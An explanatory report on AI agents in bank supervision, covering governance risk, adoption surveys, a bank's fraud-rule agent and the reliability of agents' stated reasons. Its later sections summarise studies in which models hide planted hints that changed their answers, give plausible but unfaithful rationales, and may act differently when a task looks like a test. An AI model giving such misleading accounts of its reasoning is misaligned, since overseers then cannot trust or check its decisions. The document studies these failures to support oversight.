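# AI agents in bank supervision: governance risks of autonomous reasoning, multi-step planning and distributed decisions

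## What supervisory AI systems are and what makes them agents

A supervisory AI system is an AI system that checks or judges the conduct or risks of others. In banking, public authorities use such systems to examine banks, and banks use them to monitor their own lending, staff and customers. The authorities' software is called suptech, short for supervisory technology. For most of its history, the software used by both authorities and banks did one narrow job, such as scoring a loan or flagging an odd payment, and a person did the rest. AI agents take over more of that person's work. An agent is a system that runs on a language model and pursues a goal by choosing steps, using tools such as databases and acting on the results. Several agents can also divide a piece of work among themselves. Agents speed up analysis, but they make it harder for the institution to direct, understand, correct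 and answer for the work.

### What supervisors do, and what banks' own control staff do

A bank supervisor, or supervisory authority, is a public body, such as the European Central Bank (ECB), that checks whether banks are sound and obey the rules. Banks send the authority returns, which are standard reports of figures such as capital, loans and deposits. Examiners then read the returns alongside internal papers such as board minutes, question managers, and compare the bank with others of its type. When they see a weakness, they write a finding, which is a formal statement of what is wrong. The authority can follow a finding with measures, from a deadline for repairing a control to a demand for more capital. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has more than 2,500 examiners.

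Inside the bank, risk staff estimate how much the bank could lose and whether that is within the board's limits. Compliance staff check that the business follows the law. Anti-money-laundering (AML) staff look for customers who use their accounts to disguise the proceeds of crime. Each day they review alerts, which monitoring software raises when it flags a payment or a pattern of payments. An analyst looks into the customer's history and either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it for investigation, which may end in a report to the authorities.

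Both groups weigh evidence about someone else's conduct, but the bank's staff answer to a private firm, and the authority examines their work. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about banks' AI in every routine examination, including its use in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. The two agencies were using these talks mainly to gather facts and had not yet required specific practices.

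The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) where they used to write "artificial intelligence". It covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy papers, but not statutes. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows its definition of SI from the existing statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order applies the term to the same systems that were called AI before. A modest machine-learning model that scores car loans is therefore now SI in a federal agency's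 paper. Usage is still uneven. Giella found both terms on the same State Department page, and California's governor has ordered the state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

### The working cycle of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it carries out actions based on the model's text and feeds the results back to it. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a bank has set aside enough money to cover losses on its commercial property loans.

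1. The examiner types in the goal. The program passes it to the model, together with a list of the tools the model may use and any standing instructions.
2. The model writes a plan: fetch the last eight quarterly returns, work out provisions as a share of property loans, do the same for similar banks, then look at the board minutes.
3. The model cannot open a database itself. It writes a short request in a fixed format that names the tool and the data it wants, and the program runs the request. This is a tool call.
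4. The program adds the result to the text that the model receives, and calls the model again.
5. The figures show provisions falling in a quarter when late payments rose. The first plan has no step for that, so the model revises it and adds a search of the minutes for any change in how the bank values property.
6. Tool calls, results and revisions repeat until the model treats the goal as met or the program reaches a limit on steps. Then comes the output. Here it is a draft note to the examiner, but an agent with wider permissions could send the bank a letter or close a file.

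Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, describes the general form of this cycle. The system interprets a goal, splits up the task, calls outside tools and data, keeps state from one step to the next, and revises its plan with some independence. In the simplest design, the model remembers nothing between calls, so the program keeps state by giving it a running record of the work so far. Two other records matter to anyone who later has to check the work. The reasoning trace is the text the model writes on its way to an answer, and it may not reflect what determined the answer. The execution log lists the inputs the agent read, the tools it called, the data it changed and the messages it passed.

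Agents differ from older automation in how much of a job they cover. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, points out that a compliance officer or a supervisor gathers information, interprets it, sets priorities, chooses an action and monitors what follows, which is more than classifying an input. Earlier systems automated a fixed rule or a single prediction within that sequence, whereas an agent can cover most of it.

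An institution decides how much of the chain to delegate separately from which model to buy. Han distinguishes four levels of delegated authority: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. At the first level, an AML agent retrieves evidence about an alert. At the second, it recommends what to do. At the third, it closes or escalates the alert once a person approves, and at the fourth, it monitors and acts alone. The same model can be used at all four levels, but the bank needs more evidence to defend the outcome at each higher level.

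A real example at about the third level comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes a large international bank whose agent watches continuously for new patterns of fraud, judges how serious they are and drafts rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect. Where in the process to require human approval is an open policy question. In October, the FSB called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

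### Three properties that can occur separately

In its June report, the FSB describes agents as capable of "planning, reasoning, and executing complex high-level goals independently". This description is fair, but it combines abilities that create different problems for the people who have to check the work. Each ability can exist without the others, sometimes in software that nobody would call an agent.

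Autonomous reasoning means that the system itself chooses which evidence to seek and what to infer from it. For example, an examiner might give a language model two years of a bank's board minutes and ask whether anything in them is a cause for concern, without defining what counts as concerning. The model might pick out a passage in which two directors question the treasurer, pass over forty pages about a new headquarters, and conclude that the board has doubts about the bank's funding. This involves only one model and one pass through the text, with no sequence of actions, but an examiner who disagrees with the conclusion still has to work out why the model chose that passage.

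Multi-step planning means breaking a goal into a sequence of actions in which later steps depend on earlier results. Scheduling software could do this long before language models existed. For example, if an authority needs complete returns from forty banks by Friday, a planning program can work out the order of the requests, send them and check the arithmetic in the replies. When one return fails, the program requests a corrected version from the bank and moves the comparison that needed those figures to the next day. People decided in advance what the program collects and what counts as an error, so it does not reason about the evidence. Its plan can still go wrong, for instance if it delays everything to wait for a return that will never arrive.

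In distributed decision-making, several agents, tools or organisations together produce an outcome, and none of them makes the whole decision. This requires no intelligence and can happen with fixed rules that a clerk could apply by hand. For example, a bank might check a payment against a sanctions list using an outside vendor's name-matching service, which returns a score of 82. The bank's payment system holds any payment that scores above 80, and a contractor's case-management tool cancels any held payment that no one releases within 24 hours. If the payment is cancelled and the customer asks who refused it, no single party did, because the vendor only supplied a score, the bank only applied a hold, and the contractor only enforced a deadline.

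Teams of agents tend to show all three properties at once, which makes it harder to see how decisions are distributed than in the payment example, where someone could at least draw the flow on paper. Han uses "handoff" for the transfer of one agent's output to another as input, and "orchestration" for the arrangement that determines which agents act, in what order and with what information. Han treats orchestration as a hidden layer of policy, because rearranging the agents can change what the system does even if the underlying model stays the same. A bank that approved the model without reviewing the orchestration has therefore approved only part of what produces its decisions.

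### Two cases

Two invented cases, one on each side of the supervisory relationship, put these properties to work.

In Case A, an authority uses its own agents to review a mid-sized bank. One agent reads the bank's returns and another reads its board minutes. A third chooses a group of similar banks and compares the figures. A fourth uses the others' output to draft a finding and propose a follow-up, such as a request for documents or a visit. A human examiner receives the draft and decides whether to adopt it. On Han's scale these agents only recommend, but they select nearly everything the examiner sees. If the third agent chooses unusually cautious banks for the comparison, an ordinary bank looks reckless even if every statement in the draft is true.

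In case B, a bank uses agents to sort money-laundering alerts. Its monitoring software raises more alerts than its analysts can read. The agents run on an outside provider's language model. For each alert, they collect the customer's file, recent payments and any outside information they can find, then close the alert or escalate it to a human investigator. They close most alerts, and no person reads those files. An investigator will discover the mistake if the agents escalate a harmless alert, but if they close a real case of laundering, nobody will see it at least until the authority examines the bank.

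### Governance risk and model risk

Banks and their supervisors have long dealt with model risk, the risk of loss or bad decisions because a model's output is wrong or misused. Governance risk is the risk that an institution cannot direct, understand, correct or answer for what its system does. The two often occur together in practice, so imagining a situation with only one of them helps to distinguish them.

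Suppose the agents in case B close only harmless alerts and escalate only those that deserve a closer look. Nine months later, an examiner asks why they closed a particular alert. The bank has the verdict and a paragraph of explanation, but it did not keep the agents' searches or the data they returned, and the provider has since replaced the model. The bank also decides that people should handle all alerts about one group of customers. Its staff cannot take those alerts away from the agents without shutting down the whole system, and only the provider can do that. No decision was wrong, so there is no model risk in the usual sense, but the bank still cannot show why its system acted as it did and cannot stop the system itself.

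Han has a name for the first half of that predicament, the Verifiability Gap, and defines it for a single decision as

G = max(0, ρ(A) − V)

Here A is the authority that the institution delegated to the agent, ρ(A) is the amount of verification that authority requires, and V is the amount that the surviving evidence allows. The size of the gap also depends on who is checking, by what standard and how long afterwards. A closed alert might have no gap when a colleague checks it the next morning but a wide one when an examiner checks it the following year. Subtracting V from ρ(A) makes the strong assumption that evidence can be measured on a common scale, so the formula is probably more useful as a definition than as a measurement. It has the merit of leaving out accuracy, but it also leaves out the power to halt or redirect the agent, so governance risk is broader than this gap.

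Han distinguishes two kinds of evidence for V, explainability and reproducibility. Explainability is a faithful link from the outcome back to the inputs and rules that produced it. Reproducibility is the ability to reconstruct the process from what the institution kept. A bank might rerun an AML triage perfectly and still not know why the system escalated the case, or it may hold a faithful explanation of a refused mortgage but lack the old data and system settings needed to reconstruct the refusal. Even a small change to a model can prevent reproduction. In Han's experiment on credit data from the scoring company FICO, a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold, so an auditor with only the refreshed model cannot reproduce the original refusal.

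Even an agent that appears infallible poses three problems. First, nobody can know in practice that it is infallible without the evidence that is missing here. A long run without complaints is weak support when the worst errors generate no complaints, as in case B. Second, a bank that receives a finding, as in case A, needs reasons it can contest, and a good track record does not supply them. Third, people change the rules and priorities that determine whether a decision is right, and an agent that the institution cannot redirect will keep applying the old ones.

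The opposite case, serious model risk with very little governance risk, is more familiar. A simple loan scorecard may contain a bad error, such as a weight with the wrong sign, and cost the bank a lot of money. But staff can read the formula, find the error, correct it the same afternoon and tell the authority exactly which customers it affected.

Official documents have only partly separated governance risks from performance risks. The FSB's 2024 analysis of AI grouped model risk, data quality and governance as a single vulnerability, while its June 2026 report discusses inadequate governance and inadequate performance under separate headings. In the United States, the OCC's 2026 bulletin on model risk management left part of the question for later, as the banking agencies said they would ask for public comment on the subject, with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic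 AI.

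## What agents add to supervisory analysis, and how far they are used

Authorities and banks accept these governance risks because they expect agents to make analysis more efficient. Efficiency can mean time saved, coverage or added findings, and a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in another. Time saved is the reduction in how long a task takes, counting the time people spend checking the output. Coverage is the share of the available material that a person or a system reads. Added findings are real problems that the usual process would have missed.

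In case A, suppose examiners used to read the minutes of 12 of the bank's last 60 board and committee meetings, and the agents now read all 60. Coverage rises from 20% to 100%, but the value of this depends on what was in the other 48. The authority could find out by having examiners and agents review the same banks separately, then checking every problem that only one side reported. It would also have to count false leads, since each one takes up an examiner's time. Most published figures measure time, and hardly any come from a comparison like this.

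### What authorities and banks have measured

The clearest figure for an authority's own agent comes from a 2026 article by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues for the financial data company S&P Global. They interviewed officials at an unnamed central bank that uses an internal agent to identify high-risk areas at the firms it supervises and suggest next steps to analysts. Reviews that used to take a week now take less than a day, although the article does not specify whether that includes the analysts' checking. The central bank also considers a wider range of possible risks than before, and the agent identifies issues that people making manual checks "might miss". The article does not report how many such issues the agent identified or how many proved real.

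Banks have published more numbers, though many describe simpler systems than agents. In one of the FSB's case studies, a medium-sized bank uses generative AI to draft credit proposals for small businesses. A preliminary proposal now takes 15 minutes instead of more than a day. The system matched manual review at spotting inconsistent data and possible fraud in every test case, so it saved time but produced no added findings. It extracted financial data with "over 80% accuracy", so staff may have to correct almost one item in five, which would reduce the time saved.

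Another FSB case comes closer to measuring added findings. A regional bank's machine-learning models flagged more than 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. The FSB does not report how many of those loans the bank's staff would have spotted anyway, or how many healthy borrowers the models flagged. Over 80% of the borrowers identified as at risk avoided default, which the FSB credits to the bank's early help. Healthy borrowers flagged by mistake would also avoid default, so false alarms would raise this figure.

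### The ECB's tools

Machado (2025), one of the ECB's representatives on its Supervisory Board, described the ECB's tools in an October speech, *Artificial intelligence and supervision*. Agora is a data lake, a single store that lets examiners combine datasets without copying them between systems. Athena searches millions of pages of documents, summarises them and shows its sources. Medusa gathers the documents on supervisory findings and measures in one place. Heimdall helps with "fit and proper" assessments, which check whether people are suitable to run a bank. It reads the questionnaires that banks submit, translates them where necessary and highlights passages for an examiner. Delphi combines market indicators with social media to give early warning of risks, and Navi draws the ownership and funding links within banking groups.

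As described, the tools retrieve, translate and display material, and the examiner decides what to look at next. Unlike the agents in case A, the tools do not choose their own steps towards a goal. Machado described investment in shared data, document search and a "Virtual Lab" where examiners and data scientists build prototypes, but did not mention agents. A planned "cockpit" will combine dashboards, documents and AI assistants, but Machado did not say what the assistants will be able to do unprompted.

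Machado considered deeper analysis the main gain, ahead of time saved, because AI can read large amounts of material and link many sources. That implies wider coverage and perhaps more findings, but the speech included no measurements of either. Machado also expected examiners to treat banks more consistently when they put the same question to the same data. The ECB could test that by giving one bank's file to several teams and comparing their conclusions.

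### How many authorities use AI, and how many use agents

*Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) is a stocktake for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Of the 42 authorities that responded, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, but only 12 were already using it. Most of the tools in use handled basic document work, such as drafting inspection reports or summarising news. Examiners generally chose whether to use them, and only one authority had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process.

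Some of the tools in development were more ambitious. One authority was building a system to read banks' board minutes, map the topics and diversity of opinion, and report how far each director dominated the discussion. One agent in case A does similar work. Another authority was building a system to check banks' recovery plans against legal requirements and give examiners the results in an Excel file. All the respondents belonged to an informal network on suptech, so they were probably more interested in these tools than the average authority.

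Three later surveys differ in whom they cover. Fernández and colleagues drew on a study of 148 authorities by S&P Global and the Cambridge SupTech Lab. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 130 authorities, including securities and insurance regulators, and 352 financial firms. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) covers 35 institutions.

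| Survey | Authorities and date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prenio | 42, January to March 2025 | Generative AI for supervision | 76% experimenting, developing or using; 29% using |
| Fernández and colleagues | 148, study dated December 2025 | Generative AI, by stage | 16% running pilots, 16% in limited deployment, 2% in sustained deployment |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 130, October 2025 to January 2026 | Agentic AI at pilot stage or beyond | 28% |
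| Central Banking | 35, 2026 benchmark | Any use of AI for supervision | About 74% |

These results disagree even where the questions are similar, and they do not form a trend. In the S&P study, the stages add up to 34% of authorities at the pilot stage or beyond with generative AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found 52% at about the same time, but its survey was voluntary, and the Centre warns that institutions more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. Central Banking reported a rise from 24.2% in 2025 to "more than 75%", but 25.7% of its respondents reported no use of AI, which leaves 74.3%. Only 35 institutions responded, so each one moves the total by almost three percentage points, and a change in who responded could explain part of the rise.

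The 28% for agentic AI is 34 authorities, including those that had only begun a pilot. Fernández and colleagues, who also interviewed officials at six authorities, found only a handful of authorities prototyping and testing agents, mostly for low-risk internal jobs such as summarising meetings or helping programmers. Within supervision, the early agents mainly guided inspectors as they worked. The closest match to case A is in World Bank research that the article cites, which found that some authorities are developing several agents, each to analyse one data source, and that staff question them through a central chatbot.

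Agents are more common among financial firms. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 52% of firms had reached at least the pilot stage with agentic AI. The share was 57% among fintechs (newer, technology-based financial companies) and 45% among traditional institutions.

There are good reasons to doubt how much of this is agentic. The Centre defines agentic AI strictly, as systems that pursue a goal through a series of autonomous steps, but the firms assessed themselves and nobody checked their systems against the definition. More than half of the firms spend less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet they report high maturity in generative and agentic AI. The Centre suggests that packaged products from model providers have lowered the technical barriers. That may be right, but a firm could then count a purchased chatbot that searches a few databases as agentic, alongside a system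 that closes money-laundering alerts. A survey by the chipmaker Nvidia, which the Centre also cites, found that 42% of financial institutions were "using or assessing" agentic AI, which includes firms with no agents running, and that 21% had put agents into production.

Institutions that use AI often have difficulty measuring its value. The Centre found this problem at 63% of authorities and 55% of firms, and at 76% of large financial institutions.

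### The agent that drafts fraud rules

The best-documented agent used by a bank, described in the FSB's June report, drafts fraud rules for analysts to approve. The bank's own data scientists and engineers built it in three months. It works on top of existing systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day, including card payments and online banking activity.

The FSB reports that the agent helped develop or update three quarters of the card-fraud rules. It also reports that fraud losses in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year were more than 20% lower than a year earlier, and credits the agent with contributing to the fall. The FSB published its final report on 15 October, with 12 voluntary practices for financial institutions, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

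The share of rules measures how widely the bank uses the agent and does not fit any of the three kinds of efficiency very well. It probably means the agent saved some time, but the FSB does not say how many hours, and "updating" a rule could mean anything from rewriting it to adjusting a threshold. The fall in losses would matter much more if the agent had caused it.

The FSB's unnamed bank is almost certainly the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, because the details match an April announcement by CommBank (2026). CommBank's wording is more cautious, saying that its fraud detection technology as a whole "played a role" in the fall. Two months earlier, CommBank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026) had credited a 20% fall over the same period to scam warnings in the bank's app. An explainer from CommBank (2026) mentions the fall alongside several uses of AI, including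 bots that keep scammers talking.

The agent may also have been running for only part of the period in which losses fell, or for none of it. CommBank's financial year begins in July, so the half-year in question ended in December 2025. The bank announced the agent in April 2026 and gave no start date.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the agent's effect from everything else that changed between the two periods. The new warnings, the bots and better information from other banks could each have reduced losses. Fraudsters might also have moved to easier targets, or the earlier half-year might have been unusually bad. To isolate the agent's effect, CommBank could randomly assign cards to two groups and compare their losses over the same months. One group would have only the rules that analysts wrote themselves, and the other would also have the agent's rules.

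It would also need to compare how many genuine payments the rules stopped in each group, because a bank can reduce fraud just by blocking more payments. According to IT Brief Australia, CommBank did not disclose whether the agent had measurably changed scam losses or false positives, which are genuine payments flagged as fraud, so the agent's effect on fraud remains unclear. The case does show that a large bank can build such an agent quickly and make it part of routine work, with a human check on every rule.

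### Whether authorities have to keep pace with banks

Machado argued that adopting AI gives the ECB a chance to keep pace with a financial system that AI is making more complex. Fernández and colleagues develop this argument. About 53% of financial institutions report increasing use of AI and related analysis to process large volumes of live data and speed up decisions. Their exposures can then change quickly, before an authority that relies on periodic returns and manual analysis finds out. The authority could miss early signs of a cash shortage at one bank, or a build-up of risk that is visible only across several banks. Agents would let the same number of examiners process more data sooner. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also considers the 24-point gap between firms and authorities in the use of agentic AI a potential source of supervisory risk.

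Part of the argument concerns the separate need to judge the AI that banks use. In the S&P study, 54% of authorities reported lacking the capability to assess AI tools and models. An agent may help an authority notice changes in a bank's figures, but it does less to address this shortage. To judge a bank's AI, an authority mainly needs people who can question the developers, and access to the bank's tests and execution logs. Fernández and colleagues accept that authorities do not need full technological parity with banks, and point to independent validation, audits and governance requirements as ways to address the risks while authorities build their own skills. Adopting agents also has drawbacks, including staff who check less carefully or lose skills, and reliance on the same few providers that banks use.

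The main objection to moving quickly is that many authorities lack the data and computer systems that agents would need. In the Cambridge report, Herrera, Chitman and Zárate Moreno of the Inter-American Development Bank call data "the indispensable precondition" for using AI in supervision. An authority needs a sound method for assessing risk and the legal power to demand more than balance sheets and income statements. It also needs rules for handling the data and technology that connects AI to its existing processes.

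The survey results support them. Data was an obstacle for 46% of authorities and technology for 45%, and 46% used no cloud computing. Prenio's respondents also named outdated computer systems among their most common problems. According to the World Bank's contribution to the Cambridge report, authorities in emerging and developing economies that had more advanced tools had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years. Several others had decided to repair their data and computer systems first.

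Fernández and colleagues respond that agents can help clear the data bottleneck by processing and labelling large datasets. This is plausible for untidy material that an authority already holds, such as scanned audit reports in different formats, but it does not help with data the authority never collects. If a bank reports its liquidity once a quarter, an agent that processes the return in a minute is still working with figures that may be three months old. The authority would probably gain more from requiring monthly or weekly figures than from buying an agent to read the quarterly ones.

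## Autonomous reasoning: whether an agent's stated reasons can be relied on

Suppose the agents in case A send the examiner a short draft finding that the bank's credit controls are weak. The draft cites two facts in support: 9 of the 50 loan files in an internal sample lacked a second approval, and the board's risk committee did not discuss the lapse. The examiner can also open two pages of text in which the drafting agent works its way to that conclusion. Whether the draft and this text give the agent's reasons depends on what the examiner means by "reasons".

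### Trace, explanation and justification

The two pages are a reasoning trace, with passages such as "approvals are missing in 18% of files, which is high, so controls look weak". The examiner can be certain only that the model wrote those words before it wrote the conclusion.

An explanation identifies what caused an output, so it also predicts how the output would change if that cause were different. If the missing approvals caused the finding, the agent should drop or soften it when given the same papers with all 50 approvals in place. Suppose the agent still calls the controls weak, and stops only when someone removes last year's inspection report, which criticised the same bank. Then that report caused the finding, even if the trace never mentions it. Researchers call a trace faithful when it matches the real causes of the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a lack of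 faithfulness among the limitations of current agents, since their stated reasoning may not be what caused the output.

A justification is evidence and argument that support the conclusion no matter who or what produced it. For example, if an agent cites 9 files that lack a required approval, the examiner can check whether the approvals are missing and whether the bank's rules require them without knowing anything about the agent.

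A finding can be well justified even if a bad reason led to it. For example, a restaurant inspector might pick a kitchen out of spite and find that it is filthy. A reasoning trace can also show exactly how an agent reached a finding and still contain a bad argument.

The bank mainly needs the justification, because that is what it can contest and what the law may require the authority to provide. The authority also needs the explanation, because it will use the same agents on other banks. If old inspection reports drive the findings, banks with clean records will receive too little scrutiny, and checking findings one at a time will not reveal this.

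The draft in case A gives the examiner a trace and the material for a justification, but no explanation, although the trace reads like one.

### The argument against relying on stated reasons

The case against simply reading what the agent wrote has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People need reasons in order to oversee a decision.
2. Agents supply fluent reasons.
3. Fluent reasons need not be the ones that produced the decision.
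4. So reading the stated reasons is not enough to oversee the decision.

Oversight depends only partly on an agent's stated reasons, which are one source of evidence among several. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In case B, the bank could have investigators rework 500 randomly chosen closed alerts to estimate how often the agents miss something, without reading the agents' reasoning. The FSB allowed for this in the June draft of its practices for financial institutions, which suggested more explainable AI where "appropriate and feasible", or else compensating controls, meaning other safeguards that make up for the missing explanation.

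That approach needs many similar decisions and some way to establish the right answer, and case B has both. In case A, the authority produces perhaps a few dozen findings a year, each about a different bank, and later events may never show whether a finding such as "weak credit controls" was correct. Assessing those findings therefore depends much more on the reasons given for them.

Agents write fluently. Pratama and Tseng (2026) argue in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* that this fluency makes an unfounded explanation of a credit decision dangerous, because a well-written but wrong explanation can be more persuasive than the correct one.

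An agent's stated reasons may differ from those that led to its decision. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, and they may produce coherent but misleading rationales because of bias or a tendency to please the user. This makes a mismatch plausible, but only experiments can show how often it occurs.

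### Experiments with planted hints

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of stated reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added one of six kinds of hint, each pointing to a particular answer, to multiple-choice questions from two standard exam sets. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young also reports that reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it discloses what influenced the answer.

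Those models date from early 2025. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7% of these its reasoning acknowledged the hint. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it.

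The kinds of hint that the models disclosed least are close to what a supervisory file contains. When the models were told that they had chosen a particular answer in an earlier conversation, they acknowledged this in their reasoning in 35.5% of cases. When they were told that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, the rate was 53.9%. In case A, the equivalents would be the agents' own finding from last year and a note from a senior examiner.

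These percentages depend heavily on how disclosure is scored. Young's main method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words and counted any match as disclosure. This gave an overall rate of 82.6% and a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint. Young also measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double Anthropic's figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different scoring. The studies therefore don't establish a single rate at which models disclose their reasons, but they consistently show that disclosure is partial and varies a great deal between models.

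Young's other result matters more for record-keeping. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, which may be too strong, since a short answer omits most of the reasoning before it. A draft finding is also a final answer, so an authority that files the draft and discards the trace loses the more informative record. The authority may be unable to keep the full trace, because developers of many of the newest commercial models release only a summary of the reasoning.

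Models may also behave differently in ordinary use than when a task looks like a test, so any rate measured in testing is harder to apply to real work. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Whether the text does any work

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no hints added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. An examiner could use this test by asking the agent whether the minutes show adequate control of credit risk and, in a separate session, whether they show inadequate control. If the agent confidently answered yes to both, that would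 mean the wording of the question had partly determined its answers.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this more directly by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changed. It tested 16 leading models on two tasks, school-level mathematics and judging whether a text is positive or negative. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, deleting a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Models trained through reinforcement learning to reason relied more on their steps. I would be cautious with the low figure because both tasks are easy for such models.

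 A chain of reasoning can also matter as a whole even if it survives the loss of any single sentence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint tests. They argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because a few paragraphs of prose can only compress a computation that runs in parallel across a huge network. When they tested three small models, the usual hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant traces as unfaithful. They then gave each model its original question without the hint, but pasted in the reasoning it had written under the hint's influence. That reasoning never mentioned the hint, yet it still pushed the model towards the hinted answer, so the text carried part of the influence and was not just made up afterwards. When they later added reasoning models, many of the supposedly unfaithful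 traces again passed other tests of faithfulness.

They also sampled 128 responses to each question. Among the responses that switched to the hinted answer, they calculated the chance that a set of a given size would include at least one trace mentioning the hint. With the professor hint, the chance rose to nearly 90% for one model as the set grew from 1 response to 16, but it stayed below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples barely raised the chance. An authority could run the same review several times and read all the traces, which would sometimes reveal a factor that a single trace leaves out.

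The objection shows that traces have some value, but this is less help to the examiner in case A, because an incomplete trace can omit the one thing they needed to know. Even if every step in the trace contributed to the finding, the examiner could follow them all from the missing approvals onward without learning that the agent started with approvals because of last year's report.

### Evidence from agents and from credit data

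Most of these experiments use exam questions. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) instead tests agents that make a series of decisions in simulated poker. Wang had each agent write down its estimated chance of winning, the odds on offer, the rule it was applying and its decision. Wang then compared these with one another and with the action the agent took.

The agents nearly always did what they had announced. Claude Haiku 4.5's action contradicted its stated decision only 0.7% of the time. The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In one hand, the agent put its chance of winning at 42% and restated a rule that called for raising when that chance was above about 22%. It then only matched the bet, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Misapplied rules of this kind made up a third of Haiku's classifiable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Almost all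 of Haiku's erred towards caution, and an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut them by half.

A supervisory agent could make the same error by quoting the authority's threshold for a serious weakness and then giving reasons not to apply it. The direction of the error is harder to predict, since a harsh finding and a mild one can each pass for the cautious choice. But in this case reading the trace does help, because it contains the figure, the rule and the decision, and an examiner who compares them will see that they are inconsistent.

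The experiments closest to banking concern credit, and they mostly use small models. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and lapsed licences from tables of figures. The study used SHAP, which estimates how much each input moves a prediction, to measure whether a higher value of each figure pushed the prediction up or down. It also asked the models which way each figure would push. Their answers matched the measurements between 25% and 57% of the time, while guessing among the three options would give 33%. The question was about each figure in general, so it tested the models' assumptions about bankruptcy as much as their ability to describe their own predictions. The models also predicted poorly.

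*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found a similar problem when a language model explains a separate credit model. Without measurements of what drove the credit model, the language model's ranking of the important factors only partly matched the credit model's. The language model may pick factors that a credit officer would find plausible but that the credit model did not use in that way.

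Supplying the measurements does not fully solve this. Pratama and Tseng built a credit-scoring system, measured the main factors behind its predictions and passed the top four to a small language model to put into words. In the case they audited, the text described three factors as raising the applicant's risk when the measurements showed them lowering it. This is one case, and the model had only 2.7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how often a current commercial model would make the mistake. Their remedy, checking the text after the model writes it instead of trusting careful instructions beforehand, is sensible for a model of any size. A bank can do this for a credit score because it can compare the text with the measurements, but an authority has no such measurements for an agent's opinion of a board.

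### The document the agent did not open

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose what evidence to give the model. The agents in case A choose much of their own evidence, which creates a problem that would remain even if their traces were perfectly faithful.

Suppose the figure of 9 files out of 50 comes from the risk committee's March papers. The agent searches the bank's documents for "missing approval" and "control weakness", opens a dozen of the results and drafts the finding. It never opens the internal auditors' June report, "Branch lending review: closure", because the title and summary contain none of the search terms. According to that report, all 50 files came from one branch that the bank was already investigating. The auditors then drew 400 files from the whole bank and found 4 without a second approval.

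The rate for the branch was 18%, and the rate for the bank is 1%. Every figure in the draft is accurate, and the conclusion follows reasonably well from the documents it cites. The June report would probably contradict that conclusion, but nothing in the draft shows that the report is missing. The trace cannot contain a reason for dismissing the report, because the model never received its contents.

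An agent may also miss a serious funding problem if it concentrates on credit and never looks at the treasury reports. The examiner then has no finding about funding to question.

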